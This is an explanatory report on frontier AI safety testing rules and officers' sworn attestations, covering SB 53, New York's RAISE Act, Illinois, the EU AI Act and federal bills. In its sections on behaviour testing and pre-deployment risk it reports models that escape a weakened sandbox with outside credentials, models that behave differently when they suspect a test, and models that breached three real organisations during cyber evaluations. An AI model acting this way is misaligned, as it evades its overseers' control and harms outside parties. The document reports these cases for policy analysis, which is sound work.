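# Safety testing requirements for frontier AI models and attestation under penalty of perjury

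## What are a safety testing requirement and a sworn attestation?

A safety testing requirement for AI is a legal duty on the companies that build the most capable AI models to test, before releasing a new model, whether it can do certain dangerous things. A sworn attestation is a statement of fact that someone signs under penalty of perjury, which makes it a crime to knowingly lie in it about something that matters. Lawmakers have sometimes proposed combining the two, so that a named company officer would sign for the tests and their results and could be prosecuted for lying about them. Early versions of California's SB 1047 had such a clause. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal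 of Washington State proposed a similar idea at the federal level. Executives would sign quarterly safety and compliance certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), though her plan was still a framework in late November and had not been introduced as a bill.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

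Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about virology because its developer trained it on very broad data rather than for a single job.

Computing power is easier to count than capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows how capable a model is until someone has tested it. This makes it easier to write into a statute. SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations (a hundred million billion billion), according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model to adjust it, counts towards the total. The heavier duties fall only on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates,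 exceeded $500 million.

In June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed a federal rule with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Quartz (2026) reported that the rule would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Any such threshold becomes outdated, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider the law's definitions every year.

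Few companies develop frontier AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers twelve developers with published safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The list is only a rough guide to who is at the frontier, because a company can publish a policy without having a leading model, and no Chinese developers are included.

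### Why anyone asks for tests before release

The case for testing rests mostly on three feared harms. A model might give a person of ordinary skill the expert help needed to make or release a biological or chemical weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack, or make a human attacker far more effective. It might also escape its developer's control, so that nobody can reliably correct it or shut it down. SB 53 sets the scale of harm it addresses at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

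CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) refers to recent security incidents in which AI agents, programs that act without constant human supervision, escaped the control of the companies that made them.

Testing can wait until after release for many kinds of software, but waiting is riskier for frontier AI models because developers do not fully know what their models can do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, points to abilities that appeared in sudden jumps nobody had predicted. A developer that has put a model's parameters online for anyone to download also cannot recall them. Some of the danger arises before release, since a company may use a model heavily in-house for months first. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risk from this internal use.

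*Certified Safe* retells the standard story about testing before sale. In 1937 an American drug company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide that contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, and in 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. Massengill's laboratory had tested the product for flavour, appearance and fragrance, so its chemists could have sworn truthfully that it had passed every test they gave it, even though it was poisonous.

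### Four duties that debate runs together

A law about frontier models can require a developer to test a model, report the tests, have someone outside the company check them, and have a named person swear to the report. People who favour "mandatory safety testing" often mean all four duties, but a legislature can pass any one of them alone.

Suppose a company called Larch has trained a new model. Larch has one test, a hundred questions on producing a nerve agent, and has decided that a score above 20 means the model is dangerous.

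- Under a law that requires only testing, Larch puts the hundred questions to the model, sees a score of 35, files the result in a drawer and releases the model. It has complied.
- Under a law that requires only reporting, Larch must publish a summary of whatever tests it ran. It ran none, publishes a sentence to that effect, and has complied.
- Under a law that requires only checking, Larch must open its model and records to an independent auditor. The auditor may well run the questions herself and get 35. Larch need not have tested anything, and the public need never hear of the score.
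- Under a law that requires only swearing, anything Larch chooses to tell the government about the model's safety must carry an officer's signature under penalty of perjury. Larch may say nothing. But if its chief scientist signs a statement that the model scored 12, knowing that it scored 35, she has exposed herself to prosecution, even though no law obliged her to run the test.

The law does not stop Larch from releasing the model in any of these cases. Blocking a release takes a separate power, which *Certified Safe* calls approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has seen the experiments and agreed. American regulators treat new aircraft types and new drugs this way. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the federal bills pending in December 2026, would do the same for advanced AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,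 Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Real laws combine different kinds of requirements, and SB 53 is mostly a reporting law. A large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can apparently report that they took no part at all. The law requires testing only indirectly. The developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and must then comply with it. According to the California Assembly's analysis, a July 2025 version of the bill would also have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the text the governor signed does not include that requirement. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026).

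According to CNA, Anthropic's draft federal bill would require developers to test their models, be transparent about the findings and submit to independent evaluation. CNA's account doesn't mention an oath. Jayapal's framework includes both an oath and tests in government facilities. Testing and sworn attestation are therefore separate questions, and a person can sensibly support one without the other.

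### Attestation, certification, compliance, perjury

An attestation is a named person's statement that something is true, made in a form that lets others hold that person accountable for it. An example is a signed statement that says "My team ran these tests on this model on these dates". An attestation is not necessarily made under oath.

"Certification" can mean a company officer's formal statement that the company has met a standard, or a regulator's decision about whether the public may have a product. The yearly "certification reports" in an April 2024 text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), were company statements. Developers would have sent them to a new state office, which would have reviewed them and published summaries.

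In a statement of compliance, a company declares that it has followed a particular law or its own safety framework. The statement can be true and still reveal little about the model, because a company can comply fully with a poor framework.

Perjury is the crime of knowingly telling a material lie under oath. A lie is material if it is capable of influencing the body that receives it. In the United States, a written declaration can carry the same liability without an oath if the signer declares it true "under penalty of perjury".

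Technical writing on AI also uses "attestation" in an unrelated sense. In computer security, an attestation is a digital signature from secure hardware showing that a given program ran on given data. It involves no promise from an officer and no risk of prison. Calling it "cryptographic attestation" makes confusion with the sworn kind less likely.

### What an oath changes

An oath increases the penalty for knowingly lying, but it does not make a statement true. An officer who honestly believes a model is harmless, and swears that it is, does not commit perjury if she turns out to be wrong, and the model is as dangerous as it would have been without her signature.

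SB 53 already forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But the law's penalties are civil, and the ban applies to the developer, which in practice means the company. Under a perjury clause, the person who signed a false attestation faces a criminal record and possibly prison.

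As a rough model, suppose an officer would lose *L* if someone exposed her lie, and *p* is the chance that someone exposes it and can prove she knew. If she weighs only gains and losses, she lies when her gain is greater than *p* × *L*. The oath raises *L* but by itself does little to raise *p*. Say she would pay $10 million to avoid a conviction. If the chance of conviction is one in four, the threat is equivalent to a certain loss of $2.5 million. If the chance is one in a thousand, it is equivalent to a loss of $10,000, which is small compared with the value of releasing a leading model a month early. Real people are less calculating than this, and an officer who has to sign may start asking her staff harder questions whether or not she fears discovery. Still, the value of an oath depends heavily on the odds of discovery, and those depend on what kind of claim she signs.

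### Verifiable claims

A claim that outsiders can test is usually called a verifiable claim. The term comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by some sixty authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. This standard is looser than mathematical proof, since the authors expected that most claims about AI could only be shown to be more or less probable.

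Brundage and colleagues complained that developers' claims were often too vague for anyone to assess with the information available to the public. Their examples of what developers say vary widely in how easily they can be checked. An inspector with access could catch a company breaking the promise "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but it is hard to imagine what evidence would refute a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests".

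They also borrowed a scheme from safety engineering, used in the aviation and nuclear industries, that splits a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that link the two. Larch might claim that its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent. Its evidence is a score of 12 out of 100. The argument is that a model that fails these questions would also be unable to help a determined poisoner. This holds only if Larch tried hard to get the best answers out of the model and if the questions resemble what a poisoner would need to know. If Larch doesn't justify that step, it counts as an assumption under the scheme. An officer's oath adds some support to the evidence, as a witness's testimony would, because a person with a lot to lose vouches for the score, but it doesn't support the argument.

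Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations for making claims easier to check, including outside audits, better records of how developers build their systems, and secure hardware. They did not recommend an oath. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards bodies would also have to work on companies' incentives, and a perjury clause is one tool for doing so.

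The authors wrote in 2020 that outsiders were often ill-equipped to judge whether a developer was acting on its stated principles. Hatheway (2026) makes a similar point in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writing that testing happens in private and that auditors need data and computing power that the companies control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a plan for a profession of outside auditors, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, though hiring them would not by itself create a working system of audits.

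The central question about sworn attestation is therefore what an oath adds when outsiders can hardly check what the officer swears. It may add almost nothing, because an officer whose lie goes undetected faces no punishment with or without an oath. But insiders and prosecutors may be able to detect a lie. The engineers who ran the test know the result, SB 53 already protects employees who report dangers, and a prosecutor with a subpoena can read logs that journalists can't. Much also depends on the wording. If the officer swears that the model scored 12 on a test, a colleague with the log file can contradict her, but if she swears that the model is safe, a prosecutor would have to show that she did not believe it.

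## What does testing a frontier model before release involve?

The developer makes nearly all the decisions in pre-deployment testing. It chooses which harms to test for, decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, sets the tasks, chooses how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and judges what the results mean. Each decision should produce a document or data file, and an officer who signed an attestation would be swearing about those records.

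### Choosing a threat and a threshold

Testing begins with a threat model, an account of how a frontier model could plausibly lead to severe harm. The twelve safety policies that METR compared most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of more dangerous models. Some policies also cover models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale, or hide their own aims from the developer. The tests therefore differ between companies. Cohere's policy is mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, while Google DeepMind's covers weapons of mass destruction and models that work against their developers.

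The developer then sets a capability threshold, the point at which it promises to act, such as by adding safeguards or holding back the release. Nine of the twelve policies have thresholds, many of them expressed in words. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, whereas xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Numerical thresholds are easier to check than verbal ones, but they are further from what people fear. Anyone with Larch's log file can see whether its model scored above 20, but nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that score.

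Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which are defined in words rather than numbers. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

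The wording of CB-2 changed during 2026. According to a third-party record, ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text was about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the newer text requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the newer wording seems to set a higher threshold. The record from this step has to include the dated version of the safety framework, because a model could be below CB-2 under one version but not another.

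### Building tasks and making the model try

A developer can easily rerun a set of questions like Larch's on every new model, but it mostly measures knowledge. To find out whether a model can carry out an attack, testers have to build an environment where it can try one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built such environments for hacking. Its simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps.

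One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in three of them and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished the range before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three.

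The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six could be luck, because with so few attempts the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates overlap, at about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, because the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. An officer who swore in April to the results for "Mythos Preview" would have told the truth, but about a weaker version than the one AISI tested a month later.

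The ranges are also easier than many real targets. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Scores also depend on how hard testers try to elicit a model's abilities, so a developer that wants a low score can get one by making little effort. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt on the range, and Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at that limit. On a separate suite of shorter tasks, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, but acknowledged that the cap understates what they can do.

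In seven of the twelve policies METR compared, developers say they intend to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests. To show that they did, their test records need to name the checkpoint, prompts, tools, token budget and number of attempts, and include complete transcripts of both failed and successful attempts.

### Scoring, and a trial with 153 novices

A computer can score a capture-the-flag challenge by checking whether the model retrieved the hidden text. Scoring is much harder when the threshold depends on whether a model helps a person do something dangerous. An uplift trial measures that help directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

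The largest public trial of this kind took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests were off.

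The researchers registered the trial's design before it began and their statistical plan before they knew who was in which group. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers who had no part in the analysis mixed the samples from both groups so that the scorers could not tell them apart. The team did lower the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but they did so before learning which group each participant was in and disclosed the change, so it does little damage to the result. If a company made a similar change in its private files, outsiders might never learn of it.

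The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains.

This result does not prove that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single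 AI model.

Trials like this are too slow for most release decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its successor, Mythos 5.2, ten weeks apart. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on quicker tests, but Hong and colleagues warn that high scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps a novice in a real laboratory. They also say that their result does not estimate the worst case, since both models and users improve.

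### Testing with safeguards and without them

A test score is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the safeguards were on. Suppose Larch's model scores 35 out of 100 without safeguards and 2 with them, because the finished product refuses nearly every question. An ordinary customer would see performance at the lower score, but someone who stole the model or found a way around its refusals might get results closer to the higher one. Larch would have to publish both scores for readers to judge what the model can do and whether the safeguards work.

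For this reason Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report both. They work through the four possible combinations of results:

| | The finished model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capabilities without safeguards** | Likely safe to release, even with its parameters public | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
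| **Dangerous capabilities without safeguards** | May be safe to offer through the developer's own servers, with strong security against theft | Not fit for any release until the safeguards improve |

Both measurements can miss dangers because testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do and cannot try every possible way around its safeguards.

Few companies came close to this standard when Bowen and colleagues surveyed what they published in early 2025. OpenAI reported both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining how often it refused, and Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta summed up its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence. Outside testers mostly had access only to finished models, and Bowen's team had to use a substitute for unsafeguarded versions when it compared four models in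 *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025).

Anthropic's reporting has since become more detailed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, includes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in normal use. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. It also assessed how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them. Readers therefore have to check whether each result describes the model with or without its safeguards.

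The distinction now also matters for what Anthropic sells. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Safeguards can also change after release. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The change was meant to reduce false alarms, and areas such as virology and toxicology remained barred. A filter can block fewer harmless requests without becoming weaker against harmful ones, but a test of the old filter can't show how well the new one works. The test record therefore needs to include the version of the safeguards and the date.

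### Testing behaviour as well as capability

A capability test measures what a model can do when asked. Developers also test how a model behaves, including whether it breaks rules or oversteps its instructions while pursuing an ordinary goal.

Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

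This may be great progress, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, some of the improvement could disappear outside testing. The record of a behaviour test should therefore include the scenarios, the transcripts, and how often the model appeared to suspect a test.

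### Outside testers and the release decision

Developers now often invite outsiders to test a model before release. AISI, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the testers of Opus 5.5. An outside tester's report is a valuable record because the developer didn't write it, but it should still specify which version the tester saw. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version makes the test more cautious, whereas testing a weaker one would have been misleading.

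Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for release. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the developer write a safety case showing that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. A reviewer would examine the safety case before it went to the decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator. A safety case has to go further than a safety framework, which applies to all of a developer's models, by explaining why a model that stays below the framework's thresholds is safe enough.

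In Buhl and colleagues' example safety case, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The supporting records include the evaluation report with the script that ran the tests, the names and conclusions of the experts who helped set the thresholds, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release. The case expires once improvements exceed that forecast, and the developer must then write a new one.

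The system card is the public part of this record, and it contains judgements as well as measurements. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, mainly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic had held its earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR independently reviewed that earlier decision and pointed out how much it depended on labour-intensive tests.

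In November, Anthropic again placed its newest model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. Thezvi quotes some of the evidence from the model's system card. Teams used the model to write research reports in two scenarios, and most participants in each (13 of 16 and 14 of 16) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were. Thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what number would have changed it. This is a serious gap for attestation, because a prosecutor could check the 15-day estimate against the graders' forms but would have no stated threshold for checking the conclusion.

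Thezvi disputed Anthropic's judgement about automated AI research, where the evidence is closer to the threshold. In September, Anthropic had judged Opus 5.5 partly by whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. METR later estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had sped up about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3, though for a different internal model from the one behind Mythos 5.2. Because the estimate is so uncertain, an honest officer could conclude either that the pace had doubled or that it had not.

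System cards also contain ordinary mistakes. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which had misdescribed the data used to train the model for a reasoning test. An attestation to a system card therefore needs to specify the version.

### Does testing before release come too late?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) accepts that testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. But it argues that testing a frontier model just before release can come too late, because the model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal it as soon as it exists, even if the company has stopped using it. Employees can misuse it. The model itself may pursue goals nobody intended, during training or while it works for the company. METR recommends forecasting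 capabilities before training and testing for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, with stronger security, monitoring and disclosure throughout.

A defender of pre-deployment testing can reply that most exposure still begins at release, because a company knows its employees and can watch what they do, while strangers all over the world can use a public model. METR concedes much of this in its footnotes. It agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and says developers should continue it.

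Which side is right depends on the threat. The reply is convincing for misuse by customers, who have no access until release, but much weaker for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic itself argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that catastrophic harm from several forms of this misbehaviour is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. The report also describes monitoring during training and evaluations, and a review before internal deployment, so Anthropic has adopted at least part of what METR recommended.

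Events in 2026 strengthened METR's case. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In its system card of 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It later added scenarios based on real incidents to its behaviour tests.

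These breaches happened during testing, so a legal duty that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent them. An attestation limited to test results could also omit them. An officer could truthfully swear that her company ran its cybersecurity evaluations on certain dates and obtained certain scores, without mentioning that the model broke into someone else's systems during the tests. The evidence of the break-in would be in the monitoring logs, which an attestation would have to cover separately.

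## Which laws and bills require testing, and what must a developer tell the government?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and none specifies which tests a developer must run. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and the first duties under Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely on large developers to write their own safety frameworks, follow them and publish summaries of the results. The European Union goes further and requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models. Testing by the US federal government is voluntary, though several bills would make it compulsory.

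### California leaves the choice of tests to the developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and protection against theft. The law sets no minimum for any of them. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers must say whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, but the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

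However, a promise in the framework is binding. Suppose Larch's framework commits it to asking its hundred nerve-agent questions before every release, with a danger threshold of 20. Larch would break the law if it skipped the questions, but it may change the framework. It could raise the threshold to 40, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. Larch could therefore apparently release a model under the new threshold and publish its justification weeks later. The publication requirement also covers only "material" changes, and a developer might argue that a rewording like Anthropic's revision of CB-2 is too small to count.

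Larch has to publish summaries of its risk assessments in a transparency report on its website by the day it releases the model. A system card that contains this information is enough. No state office has to receive, read or approve the report.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, Larch must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. They are the only regular report that covers a model before release, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. If Larch's engineers work with a dangerous model for two months before anyone outside the company can use it, the public may learn nothing about it in that time.

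Larch may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This would help an investigator later compare the published version with the original.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic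 risk. Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report that its models had broken into three organisations, assuming nobody was hurt.

### New York dropped its testing requirement

New York's RAISE Act originally required a developer to test a frontier model before deployment to find out whether it created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes this version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The Act didn't define how much risk was unreasonable.

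Hochul had already agreed with legislators to amend it. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with text that closely follows SB 53 and omits the explicit duty to test. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York gives its regulator more control over reporting than California does, and earlier notice of incidents. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, receives the confidential summaries about internal use, and a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. Under current guidance, these summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers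 have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, although both states define an incident the same way.

Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement that lists their owners, addresses and three contact people. They may not develop or deploy a frontier model in New York without this statement, but the specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for companies of this size.

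A new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York may therefore gain some ability to test models itself, but the Act does not require developers to hand over their models for testing.

### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to register from 1 January 2027 and to have a safety framework from 1 January 2028, when annual independent audits of compliance also begin. As in California, developers must publish a report by the time they release a model and send the state regular summaries about internal use. In Illinois, these go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk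 summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to check.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while those closer to existing industry practice had become law. For example, legislators dropped the outside evaluation requirement from both RAISE and SB 53. Illinois kept it, and a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, also includes it but is not close to passing.

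### The European Union requires evaluations

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires testing. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also document that testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

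Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't list particular tests, but a voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail. A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer that rejects the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses.

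Larch could not lawfully release such a model in Europe without testing it, although it would still choose many of the questions. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models than any American state law and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The AI Act itself does not require third-party evaluation.

### Federal testing is voluntary

The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release.

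The White House briefly considered going further after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". President Trump's executive order of 2 June was much weaker. It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

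The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. None of these arrangements makes it illegal to release an untested model.

The government can restrict a model without a law on safety testing. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and Fable for people who were not U.S. citizens.

### Who would test under the federal bills?

The main federal bills differ on whether the government or private evaluators should examine models, and on how easily officials should be able to stop a release.

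Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed government testing in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Their bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system unless they take part in it.

The American AI Security Act would make the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for testing covered AI models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. Before first releasing a covered model, or re-releasing it after a substantial change, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make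 chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

If the government missed its deadline, though, the developer could go ahead, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how many skilled testers the NSA could spare. The reviews could also slow developers down considerably. A full 60-day review would have taken most of the ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

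Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government ones. This is a strong argument for government testing of cyberattack and weapons risks, where classified knowledge may help testers decide what to look for. It is weaker for the risk that models escape their developers' control, which MeriTalk's account of the review does not list.

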